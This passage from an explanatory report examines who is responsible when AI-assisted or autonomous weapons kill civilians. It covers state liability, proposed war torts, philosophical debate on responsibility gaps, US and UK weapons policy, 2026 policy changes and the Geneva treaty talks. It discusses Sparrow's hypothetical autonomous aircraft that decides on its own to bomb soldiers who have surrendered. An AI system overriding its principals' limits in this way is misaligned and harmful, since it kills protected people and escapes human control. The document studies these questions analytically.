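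But state responsibility also has a gap. If Pacholska is right about honest and reasonable mistakes, a state that took every feasible precaution owes the clinic's patients nothing under the law of war. She also points out that lawyers have not settled how to classify wrong information from an AI system. It could be a mistake of fact, like a scout's false report, or a technical error, which lawyers have traditionally not treated as a breach. A state would therefore have reason to call every bad software proposal a technical error.

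Most victims also have no court that can hear a claim against the attacking state. The ICC can order reparations, but only against a person it has convicted. Governments sometimes pay voluntarily. In 1996 the United States agreed, without admitting legal liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air 655. Some scholars infer from such payments that honest mistakes are lawful. Pacholska finds this unconvincing because states compensate people for obvious violations in the same way.

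### Crootof's war torts

A tort is a wrong for which whoever caused the harm owes compensation, whether or not it was also a crime. Crootof proposes an international equivalent for war. Criminal law is suited to conduct that states want to eliminate, such as massacres, whereas tort law can regulate activities that are useful but dangerous. She compares autonomous weapons to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which injured many people without anyone intending it and led courts to develop modern tort law.

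In the 2016 article, Crootof defines war torts as serious violations of the law of war for which a state must answer even if no individual acted wilfully. Crootof argues for strict liability, under which claimants would not have to prove fault. A 2022 article with the same title extends the idea to lawful attacks that harm civilians. With that extension, the clinic's patients could claim compensation in all three versions of the case, including the one in which nobody had reason to doubt the file.

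Strict liability would also give governments a financial reason to test their software, because they would pay for every mistake. A commander who fears prosecution, by contrast, may prefer not to know the error rate. The effect would depend on the size of the payments. At $10,000 for each death, a state would owe $120,000 for the 12 people killed in the clinic, perhaps less than the price of a missile, and a rich state might simply pay. Compensation at that level would do little to deter careless strikes, and the families would not learn from it whether someone had ignored a warning.

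No system of international tort liability for such strikes exists, and Crootof acknowledges that states have shown little interest in creating one. Governments would have to agree to pay enemy civilians during or after a war, based on evidence that their own officers often control. A claims body would have to establish, for example, who bombed a clinic and who died there, which is difficult when the attacking force does not visit the site and keeps its strike logs secret.

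## Whether moral responsibility gets lost between people and machines

Even if no court can convict anyone for bombing the clinic, the patients' families may think somebody was to blame. People can be morally responsible for harms that no criminal law covers. But some philosophers argue that when software makes enough of the choices, nobody is morally responsible either. They call this a responsibility gap, where someone ought to be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

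### Blame, punishment, explanation and repair

The families could want someone to blame, someone to punish, an explanation or compensation. A person deserves blame if she acted badly without an excuse. Punishing her requires a stronger justification. Someone who skips a check, for example, may deserve resentment but not prison.

People sometimes owe an explanation even when they deserve no blame. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) imagines a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber. Everyone knows that the rescue is risky and that the climber will die without it. The rescue fails, and the climber and one ranger die. The commander may have decided correctly, but she still has to answer for taking the risk, and she may owe the ranger's family an apology. A state or company can also have a duty to repair harm even if nobody in it did anything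 wrong.

An army could therefore explain the clinic strike fully and compensate the families without punishing anyone. Whether that would leave a responsibility gap depends on which kind of responsibility is meant.

### The argument for a gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from how we ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. If a candle sets fire to a house, the person who lit it is responsible if it burned normally, and the manufacturer is responsible if it exploded. An instruction manual transfers control to the operator by describing what the machine will do. A machine that keeps learning while in use does not fit this arrangement, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict its behaviour. In one example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important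 meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines a future autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Together, the two papers suggest the following argument:

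1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The programmers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon can neither predict nor control its choices.
3. The commander who sends it into battle does not control them either.
4. The weapon cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. There is no other candidate, so nobody is responsible for the people it wrongly kills.
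6. A just war requires that someone can be held responsible for such deaths, so using the weapon is wrong.

Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. If the programmers warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army also accepted that risk by using it. He agrees that a commander is responsible when an artillery shell lands off target, and he would say the same of a merely unreliable weapon. But he thinks it becomes unfair to hold her responsible once the weapon really chooses its own targets.

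He defends the fourth premise by arguing that punishment requires suffering. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but this would not be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that mattered morally. If it did, we would have to care about its death as we do about a soldier's, and sending it to war in a soldier's place would no longer spare anyone.

The sixth premise is about respect. Sparrow thinks the least we owe our enemies is for someone to accept responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who that is and what the reasons were. He allows for accidents in which nobody is responsible, and objects only to weapons that typically produce such cases. Matthias thinks modern societies cannot do without learning machines and will have to change their laws and moral practices.

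The third premise is the easiest to attack, as Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers shows. He thinks such children are independent enough that their commanders do not control them, but too immature to be responsible themselves. Simpson and Müller (2015) reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, was plainly responsible for killings by the children his group abducted and armed. Anyone who gives a weapon to someone who cannot use it competently is responsible for the result. The same seems true of a commander who releases a weapon that she has reason to think cannot tell soldiers from prisoners, even if she does not control what it does afterwards.

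The fifth premise is also doubtful, because many other people could be responsible, including those who tested the weapon, bought it or set the rules for its use.

### What survives when a person selects the target

Sparrow accepts that the problem does not arise, at least for some time, if a person approves every use of lethal force. He expects armies to stop requiring this approval because combat is speeding up and enemies can jam the radio link. But an operator can mark a target before the link fails, as in Operation Spiderweb.

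An operator who selects a target normally has the control that moral responsibility requires. Whether a bomb hits a clinic, for example, depends on whether he approves the strike. If the weapon fails and attacks a fuel truck that nobody selected, the case is more like an accident with a defective product. We would ask whether the manufacturer built the weapon badly or the operator ignored a known limitation.

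The knowledge requirement is harder to meet. Sparrow describes fighter pilots who see the world as moving icons that software has already labelled friend or foe. He asks whether a pilot is still responsible for destroying a target if the label was wrong. The operator who approves the strike on the clinic is in the same position, because he controls the strike but is mistaken about its target.

Adding a human check may not prevent responsibility from being lost. Matthias considers a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He argues that requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose, because nobody would need it if an expert were available. He also thinks supervision is impossible when the machine has better information than its operator or works too fast for the operator to follow.

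Human supervision does not always cancel the time that automation saves. Software can save an analyst days of searching even if she checks every result. A rural hospital may have no pathologist to check the software's results, but a commander who leaves no time to check targets that are fixed buildings has usually chosen to do without supervision.

Any responsibility gap in a semi-autonomous strike is more likely to concern how the software labels the target than the decision to attack. Himmelreich proposes that a responsibility gap exists when nobody is responsible for something a machine does, but a person who did the same thing would be. Suppose the software labels a clinic as an ammunition store because it relies on a ten-year-old photograph. We could blame a human analyst for the same mistake if he had not checked the date. But whoever gave the software the old photograph, or fielded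 it without a way to check dates, may have been just as careless. If even a careful analyst would have made the mistake, he would not deserve blame either, so by this definition there is no gap.

Two difficult cases remain. In the first, software makes a bizarre error that no competent person would make and no reasonable test would have revealed. In the second, several people each make a small mistake, none of which seems serious enough to explain 12 deaths.

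### Sharing responsibility along the chain of command

Armies already divide work among people who see only part of it. Marcus Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (2013) that this solves Sparrow's problem, because the military hierarchy distributes responsibility among decision makers at different levels and limits how freely subordinates can act. On this view, it is a mistake to look for one person to carry all the blame. A general can be responsible for setting the deadline, a colonel for approving an unchecked list, and an operator for ignoring a visible red cross.

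Shared responsibility describes the failures behind the Minab strike better than holding only the programmer, the commander or the machine responsible. But if the analyst, the operator and the commander all acted reasonably on what they knew, their combined contributions do not make any of them guilty, and there is no responsibility for them to share.

Sometimes the fault lies in how someone arranged the work. Suppose five people handle a target file, and each has an independent 10% chance of introducing an error that nobody later catches. The chance of at least one such error is about 41%. Whoever set up the process without a final check created this larger risk, and that person may deserve more blame than any of the five if she knew or should have known how the individual risks combined.

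Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, also thinks that existing ideas are enough. He regards even an autonomous weapon as a sophisticated tool, and relies on shared moral responsibility and the legal doctrine of command responsibility. Shared responsibility can cover careless mistakes, but the legal doctrine does not apply to the commander of an operator who honestly mistook the clinic for a store.

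### Control over a risk

Himmelreich accepts, for the sake of argument, that responsibility requires control. On his strict definition, a commander controls an outcome if it would occur whenever she gave a certain order in relevantly similar situations, and would not occur if she did not give it. A commander who sends an autonomous aircraft to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets does not control whether it bombs one particular column, since it might have found another column or none. But she does control whether it flies, and so whether people in the region face the risk of attack.

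Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer with two victims and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which victim dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. Himmelreich concludes that the commander can be responsible for the risk she imposed, even if she is not, strictly speaking, responsible for the particular deaths.

The comparison works because the killer knows that someone will die. Himmelreich says the commander controls the outcome that the aircraft flies and then bombs some targets or none. That outcome occurs whatever the aircraft does after take-off, so she controls it equally well whether the chance of a massacre is one in two or one in a million. Because she has this control, she must explain to the families why she launched the aircraft, but whether she deserves blame depends on how large the risk was, what she knew about it and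 what she hoped to gain. Himmelreich leaves open when such a commander is blameworthy and how improbable a harm must be to fall outside the risk she took.

Semi-autonomous weapons avoid much of this difficulty because the commander or operator picks the clinic itself as the target, so he controls the particular outcome even on Himmelreich's strict definition. But he may not know that the target is a clinic. On this point, Himmelreich says only that anyone can foresee some mistakes and that higher stakes demand more care. This gives the operator a reason to check the list but doesn't help him identify which building is the clinic.

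### Failures that society tolerates

We accept some deaths from bridges and medicines without assuming that somebody is to blame for each one. Simpson and Müller apply the same reasoning to weapons. If a 7-ton truck brings down a bridge marked for 5 tons, the driver is responsible. If the bridge collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, it may be nobody's fault, because building it to survive such a flood would have taken money from better uses.

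Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability a tolerance level. Public authorities have to set it, engineers have to meet it, and commanders have to use the weapon only in the conditions for which it was tested. If they all do so and the weapon still kills a civilian, perhaps nobody deserves blame. Simpson and Müller accept this gap in blame and do not think it makes the weapon wrong to use. They treat compensation as a separate matter, giving the example of the malaria drug mefloquine, which makes a few patients hallucinate. Its manufacturer may owe those patients compensation even if it was right to sell the drug.

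Unlike the patients, civilians in a war have not agreed to the risk, and the weapon mainly protects the other side's soldiers. Simpson and Müller therefore set two conditions. The weapon must expose civilians to less risk of wrongful death than human forces would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. If both hold, civilians benefit too. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 are expected to die. A policy that removed the risk for half of them and halved it for the rest would make everyone safer, though not equally, and would reduce the expected deaths to 10.

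This is a good answer to the objection that any unequal distribution of risk is unfair, but its first condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose a staff without software attacks 50 buildings and gets 10% of them wrong, or five. With software it attacks 1,000 buildings and gets only 4% wrong, or 40. Each strike is more accurate, but civilians face eight times as many wrong strikes. Simpson and Müller compare the risks from whole military operations, so this force would fail their test unless the extra strikes spared civilians from something worse.

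Somebody also has to measure the risk, and mistaken strikes are harder to count than collapsed bridges because they can go unrecorded, as Azmat Khan's findings showed. An army that does not count its errors cannot claim that they fall within a tolerable limit. Simpson and Müller's argument excuses fewer people than it first seems to, because by their reasoning, authorities that field such a weapon without setting and testing a standard are to blame for resulting deaths that a proper standard would have prevented.

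### The moral crumple zone

Matthias and Sparrow worry that nobody will be responsible, while Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that people will blame someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation.

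Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading they relied on wrongly suggested there was plenty. A valve had jammed open, and managers had put off repairs to a part of the plant that kept clogging. Less than two weeks later, a Los Angeles Times headline attributed the accident mainly to human error, referring to the operators rather than the people who had designed the control room or postponed the repairs.

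Certification rules can also shift blame onto human operators. After ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Elish points out that no certificate covered the interaction between the autopilot and the crew. Because the autopilot had met its own standard, only the pilots were left to blame.

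Elish expects moral crumple zones, in which operators take the blame for failures they had little control over, to form mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, when journalists and officials look for a cause before the technical evidence is in. She does not claim that operators are innocent or that they always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display showed that no dose had been delivered, so technicians gave another. By the time the press blamed the computer, investigators had spent months on the case and traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians had had no way to see it.

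Her concept reverses the worry about a gap, but both problems can occur in the same case. If responsibility is spread so thinly that nobody clearly deserves blame, an institution may be tempted to assign it all to the operator. Sparrow anticipates this when he says that armies could simply decide to hold the commanding officer responsible, which would be unfair if the officer could not control the weapon. Punishing that officer might also give the relatives the wrong person to blame.

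American military cases only partly fit Elish's pattern. The Army board's call to reprimand the Patriot tactical director fits it, as does the notoriety of the drone crew in the Uruzgan case. But senior officers were also reprimanded over Uruzgan, and the Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul strike. When an armed force keeps its operators' names secret, the public cannot easily blame them, and blame may fall on no one.

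### Tracking and tracing with 20 seconds or 20 minutes

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in 2018. Under the tracking condition, the system has to respond to the relevant human reasons for and against an action. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system has to understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for its effects. The system can include the people and procedures around the software, so the conditions apply to a targeting staff as well as a weapon.

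The presence of patients is a decisive reason not to bomb a clinic that no fighters are using. We can test for tracking by asking whether the strike would have stopped if the building had become such a clinic.

| What the operator has | Would the strike stop? | Who is likely to meet the tracing condition? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds and the software's file | Almost never | The commander who set the limit, if she knows what it prevents |
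| 20 minutes and the same file | Only if the file contains a clue | The operator too, if he knows the file may be old |
| 20 minutes, a recent image and authority to refuse | Usually | The operator and the commander, if both know the software's limits |

The operator with 20 seconds to decide has control in Himmelreich's sense, since the bomb falls only if he approves. But he would approve a strike on a clinic the same way he would approve one on an ammunition store, so the procedure does not respond to the difference between them. He needs more time, evidence that could change his mind, and a commander who will accept a refusal.

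The tracing condition helps show who is to blame when tracking fails. If the commander knows that 20 seconds is too short to recognise a clinic, she bears more of the blame than an operator who has no way to get more time. But he is not necessarily innocent, and if he realises that his approval adds nothing and never says so, he at least owes an explanation for continuing. An operator with 20 minutes may fail the tracing condition if he wrongly believes that the software has already checked the age of the record, as some Central Command staff apparently did before Minab. Responsibility then shifts towards whoever trained him, or whoever knew of the misunderstanding and did not correct it.

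Neither condition determines how much blame anyone deserves. Himmelreich interprets tracking as requiring the machine to respond to moral reasons. On that interpretation, tracking cannot be necessary for blame, because a pilot in Kherson who steers a drone at a cyclist is entirely to blame even though the drone responds to no moral reasons. Tracking is more useful as a standard for designing weapons and review procedures, because an army can use it to work out what a check must be able to detect to be worth having.

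### Records and the right to an answer

Two publications disagree about how software affects accountability. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that an audit trail can provide the evidence needed to hold a commander to account. He also thinks that no one can ethically use a system whose behaviour they cannot reliably understand in the circumstances, and that those who authorise it anyway remain culpable. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons obscure command responsibility because they divide the decision.

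Which of them is right about a particular strike depends partly on the records. If a log shows only that the operator clicked "approve" after 20 seconds, he is the obvious person to blame. If it also shows who set the quota, how old the photograph was and which warnings reached the commander, blame can shift to the people who had more control. Where everybody acted reasonably, there is no culprit to find, but the log can still help the army explain what happened.

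Oxford Political Review bases its case on the right to a remedy, which includes a hearing before an independent and impartial body and some form of reparation. Families can have a claim to both even if nobody deserves punishment. If an army keeps the log secret and investigates itself, the families will have no answer, even if the army knows exactly who approved the clinic as a target and why.

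## What states require of operators and commanders

A state can specify, before any strike takes place, how operators must train, what they must check and who will examine the results. In 2012 the United States became the first country to publish a detailed policy of this kind for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Most of its rules concern the weapon and the people who build, test or fire it, and few concern the staff who compile target lists.

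### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement applies mainly to the design, so a drone that lets its operator study a target for an hour meets it even if a commander allows only 20 seconds to do so. Commanders and operators have a separate duty to act "with appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

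Engineers must design the operator's screen to make clear which actions the operator has to take, which the system will take by itself, and what state the system is in. A Patriot display that met this standard might have warned the tactical director in 2003 that ordering launchers to "ready" would cause one to fire. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, look for unexpected behaviour, and test again when the software changes.

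Human Rights Watch notes that the 2012 version of the US directive on autonomy in weapons required the Pentagon to "ensure" that weapons were robust, whereas the 2023 version calls for tests that provide "sufficient confidence". The newer wording is more realistic, because no test can rule out failure, but it leaves open how much confidence is enough. A weapon that picks the wrong object 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 tests in a row. To be equally sure that the error rate is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 successful tests in a row.

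Each military service must certify that its operators have trained to use the weapon with appropriate judgment. It must also review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon can't do. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations of a particular kind or in a particular region, must use each weapon in a way that fits its design, testing and training. If engineers have tested a drone's tracking software only on armoured vehicles in open desert, a commander who sends the drone after a van in city traffic would probably break this rule, even if the operator marks the right van.

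The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate". In a 2016 statement, the American mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness by saying that the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. Just Security lists some of them, including the weapon's function, the time available and the ways it might fail. This defence is reasonable for a gun that has seconds to stop an incoming missile, but much weaker for a planned strike on a building, where the Pentagon could easily set a minimum, such as a recent image of every target. The directive sets no such minimum, and Human Rights Watch adds that the directive does not make clear who decides what is appropriate.

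The directive's main purpose is to reduce "unintended engagements", which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The definition also covers civilian harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, applied a similar standard to AI when he said that people must be confident "it's going to deliver violence only where we intend", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). But at Minab the officers intended to hit the building, a school, because they thought it belonged to a naval base. Testing whether a missile hits its intended target would not detect that mistake.

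### Senior review and the weapons that skip it

Three senior US defense officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

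At the first review, reviewers check that the design allows human judgment, limits the time and area of an engagement, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, the service must have shown that the training and the operator's screen are effective, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

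| Weapons that skip senior review | Condition |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | They have no autonomous mode |
| Supervised autonomous defences for bases and for crewed ships or vehicles | They engage only equipment, and only to stop urgent or massed attacks |
| Supervised autonomous defences for deployed drones and uncrewed vessels | They engage only equipment |
| Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force | They engage only equipment |

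The first row covers most of the weapons in the strikes described so far. These weapons still need testing, operator training and a legal review, and someone has to record why the senior review does not apply. But the legal review of a missile covers whether the armed forces may lawfully own and use it, and does not check whether a particular target list is accurate.

The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Outsiders know little about how often officials have used the review or the waiver. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. In January 2023 an official declined to discuss individual weapons, and a Pentagon spokesperson gave much the same answer to DefenseScoop (2023) that September.

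Congress has enacted a section on notification of waivers, listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. These notices can alert Congress when officials waive a weapon's required review. They will not cover semi-autonomous weapons, which need no waiver because they need no senior review.

The review is also not independent. A working group advises the senior officials, and all its members must be federal employees or serving military personnel. They may know the weapon well, but they work for the government that wants to use it.

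### What changed in 2026

In April the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the manual on how American forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon did not publish the text, but Bloomberg News reviewed it. A new chapter on the future contrasts current systems, where a person initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

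If AI initiated attacks, an inattentive operator would let them go ahead, as could happen with a Patriot battery in automatic mode. The chapter is a forecast and does not authorise such weapons. Elsewhere the doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI and keeps commanders responsible for "priorities, effects, and timing", whatever tool they use. It also includes new material on reducing civilian harm. It says that AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply any.

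A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Horowitz has pointed out that no American rule requires this, so the official was describing a practice that the Pentagon could change without breaking its own policy.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, on AI and national security. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, revoked some of the earlier administration's restrictions. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of the directive after that. The update is meant to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

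That instruction does not mention human judgment, although the Pentagon could keep the phrase in a new text. Respect for the chain of command determines who may give an order, but a bad target list can still pass through every level of that chain. The memorandum also holds commanders accountable for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, but that passage does not protect people in the country under attack. The memorandum's requirement of "controllability", defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, is more useful to them.

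The memorandum followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic wanted a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, while Hegseth insisted that the military be free to use it in any way the Pentagon considered lawful. The White House now wants to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on. This would weaken one outside check on military use of AI, although a software supplier is poorly suited to enforcing the law of war and would rarely know what was on a target list.

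The 90 days ended on 3 September, and no updated directive had appeared publicly by early December. The Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine, but the 2023 version remains the latest public text.

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A Pentagon memo of 30 November set a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial capability. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

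The plan could change who is responsible for what. Under the 2023 directive, the services mostly develop and test weapons and train operators, and combatant commanders use the weapons within the limits of that testing and training. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", so one headquarters might both build drones and direct their use. Special Operations Command already combines these roles to some extent. A commander whose own forces will use a weapon has a good reason to fix a bad interface before buying it, which might help with the procurement failures that Ding describes. But the same commander would be certifying that operators were ready while under orders to build up drone forces rapidly.

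### Meaningful human control

Britain's Ministry of Defence, in its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, treats the American and British wording as two of three formulas in use among Australia's partners, all based on the same law. The British formula has the same weakness as the American one, because the ministry that wants to use the weapon also decides how much human involvement the context requires.

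Campaigners have proposed meaningful human control as a stricter legal standard. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic want a treaty that would ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. The treaty would also regulate all other autonomous weapons enough to keep them under such control.

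Control is a stronger requirement than judgment. A commander who thinks carefully before launching a drone that searches for enemy radars exercises judgment, but it is doubtful that she controls the drone if she cannot recall it when a hospital generator confuses its sensor. Human Rights Watch argues that "control" covers both the mental decision and the physical ability to act on it. American diplomats have repeatedly objected to the word, and the Pentagon removed several references to it from the 2023 directive. An official explained that people kept asking what "control" meant and how it differed from judgment.

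The objection has some merit, since a soldier needs to know what a rule requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross has tried to answer it with limits that a commander could apply. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and those that target people directly. In 2021 it proposed restricting the rest by type of target, duration, area and scale of use. It also proposed requiring that a person be able to supervise them and intervene in time.

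Matthew Miller's model, which is based on command responsibility, requires commanders to understand the weapon, limit the time and space in which it operates, and be able to investigate what it does. Similarly, a court asks what a commander knew, whether she could restrain her soldiers, and whether she could discover and punish their crimes. Buchan and Tsagourias would treat the weapon as a subordinate, but Miller's conditions can be useful without that step because they describe what the commander must be able to do before she uses the weapon.

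The limit on time and space is the easiest of the three to turn into an order. For example, a drone that flies at 20 metres a second and may search for 20 minutes could end up anywhere within 24 kilometres, an area of about 1,800 square kilometres. If the commander cuts the search to two minutes, the area shrinks to about 18 square kilometres. Her staff can then learn far more about who lives there, and the tanks she wants to hit have less time to scatter.

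An investigation depends on what the weapon records and where the recording goes. A drone that loses its link 20 seconds before impact usually destroys the last 20 seconds of its video when it hits. If it hits a bus, investigators may have a record of the operator marking a tank as the target but no video of what the seeker followed after the link was lost. A commander could partly solve this by having a second drone film the strike, or by banning the weapon's use near roads with civilian traffic.

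A human can choose a target without having meaningful control, and even meeting Miller's conditions would not guarantee a sound choice. The Tomahawk is a familiar missile, and its users could set its destination and predict when it would reach Minab. Some Pentagon personnel also knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The commanders may well have met all three of Miller's conditions for the missile itself, but they did not understand the building, or perhaps the software that had listed it.

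### The treaty talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 the convention's group of governmental experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument but did not settle whether the instrument would be legally binding. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots urged governments to use these elements to negotiate a binding protocol within a year.

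The convention's review conference, held from 16 to 21 November, gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. According to the Turkish broadcaster A News, the experts are to recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take. They could propose a binding protocol or something weaker, such as a declaration.

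UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, nevertheless called the mandate a "significant achievement" because a binding instrument remained possible. The Red Cross regretted what it called a missed opportunity, A News reported. Both descriptions are fair because governments have moved from discussion to drafting, but no state has accepted a new obligation, and none will have to under this mandate before 2028.

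The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a proposal with wide support. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. At the conference in Geneva, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty. The United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

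Supporters could move the talks to the General Assembly, where a majority could start negotiations. They might get a stronger treaty there, but probably without the countries that build the most advanced weapons. The treaty could still affect those countries indirectly, for example if their allies refused to host weapons it banned.

### Whether existing law is enough

Governments that oppose new binding rules can point out that the law of war already applies to every weapon, whether a scout or a computer identifies the target. A force willing to break that law would probably break a narrower rule too. Detailed rules may also become outdated. A treaty based on today's software could ban a system that later proves safer than a tired crew, or miss a dangerous one that works differently.

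These requirements are also hard to enforce, because an inspector cannot tell from a drone's wreckage whether the operator or the software chose the target, as the dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya showed. A state could switch off the autonomous mode for a demonstration and use it in battle.

One argument for binding rules is that weapons described as autonomous are already in use. Russia deployed the V2U drone in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence has described it as autonomous, and Just Security notes that it can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. The UN human rights office warns that unless states prohibit weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals could obtain them. A ban would not stop every such group, but it could give states a common reason to restrict sales.

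General duties also leave important details to the attacker. The law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks, but it does not limit how many minutes a weapon may search without supervision or require anyone to keep its video. If a treaty required states to keep the video, failing to produce it would itself be a breach, and nobody would first have to prove what happened in the strike. The requirement would also partly solve the inspection problem, since investigators could compare the records with the wreckage.

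A treaty would be harder to change than a national policy. In 2026 the US president ordered changes to the Pentagon's directive within 90 days. A government normally has to give public notice before it leaves a treaty.

The duty to spare civilians is already clear, but the argument that existing law suffices is much weaker when it comes to the habits and records that make compliance likely. Most treaty proposals would do little to address this because they concern weapons that select their own targets. An operator who accepts a name from Israel's Lavender system in 20 seconds has, under the usual definitions, selected the target himself. For semi-autonomous weapons, national rules on target checking could therefore matter more than a treaty on autonomous ones.

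### Four failures and the rules that might prevent them

Most of the failures in earlier strikes have some counterpart in the American directive, but the match is often poor.

| Failure | Closest requirement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Haste | Commanders and operators act with "appropriate care" | A minimum time for each target or a limit on the number |
| Stale data | The weapon's data sources are open to audit by relevant staff | Separate targeting software and the intelligence database behind it |
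| Weak training | Services certify operators and review their training | Staff who use targeting software but do not operate a weapon |
| No independent review | Senior officials approve some autonomous weapons | Semi-autonomous weapons, target lists and past strikes |

Official policy sometimes adds to the pressure for speed. On 28 September Hegseth signed a memo to get counter-drone defences to troops faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish reviewing such weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, and an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation. A corrected version followed in November, so some details may have changed.

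There is good reason to review these weapons quickly, because troops without them may die. Ten days may also be enough for a simple system that another service has already tested. But requiring a signed explanation only for refusals gives a busy reviewer a reason to approve. The same incentive would be far more dangerous in approving fixed targets, where the attacker often loses little by waiting.

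Software could help detect outdated data. The new targeting doctrine suggests that AI may compare information from several sources to check its accuracy. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg News that an automatic comparison with public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. The school at Minab had a public website, so such a check might well have flagged the error. The sources must be independent for the check to be useful, because databases that copied the same 2012 entry would all list the school as a naval building.

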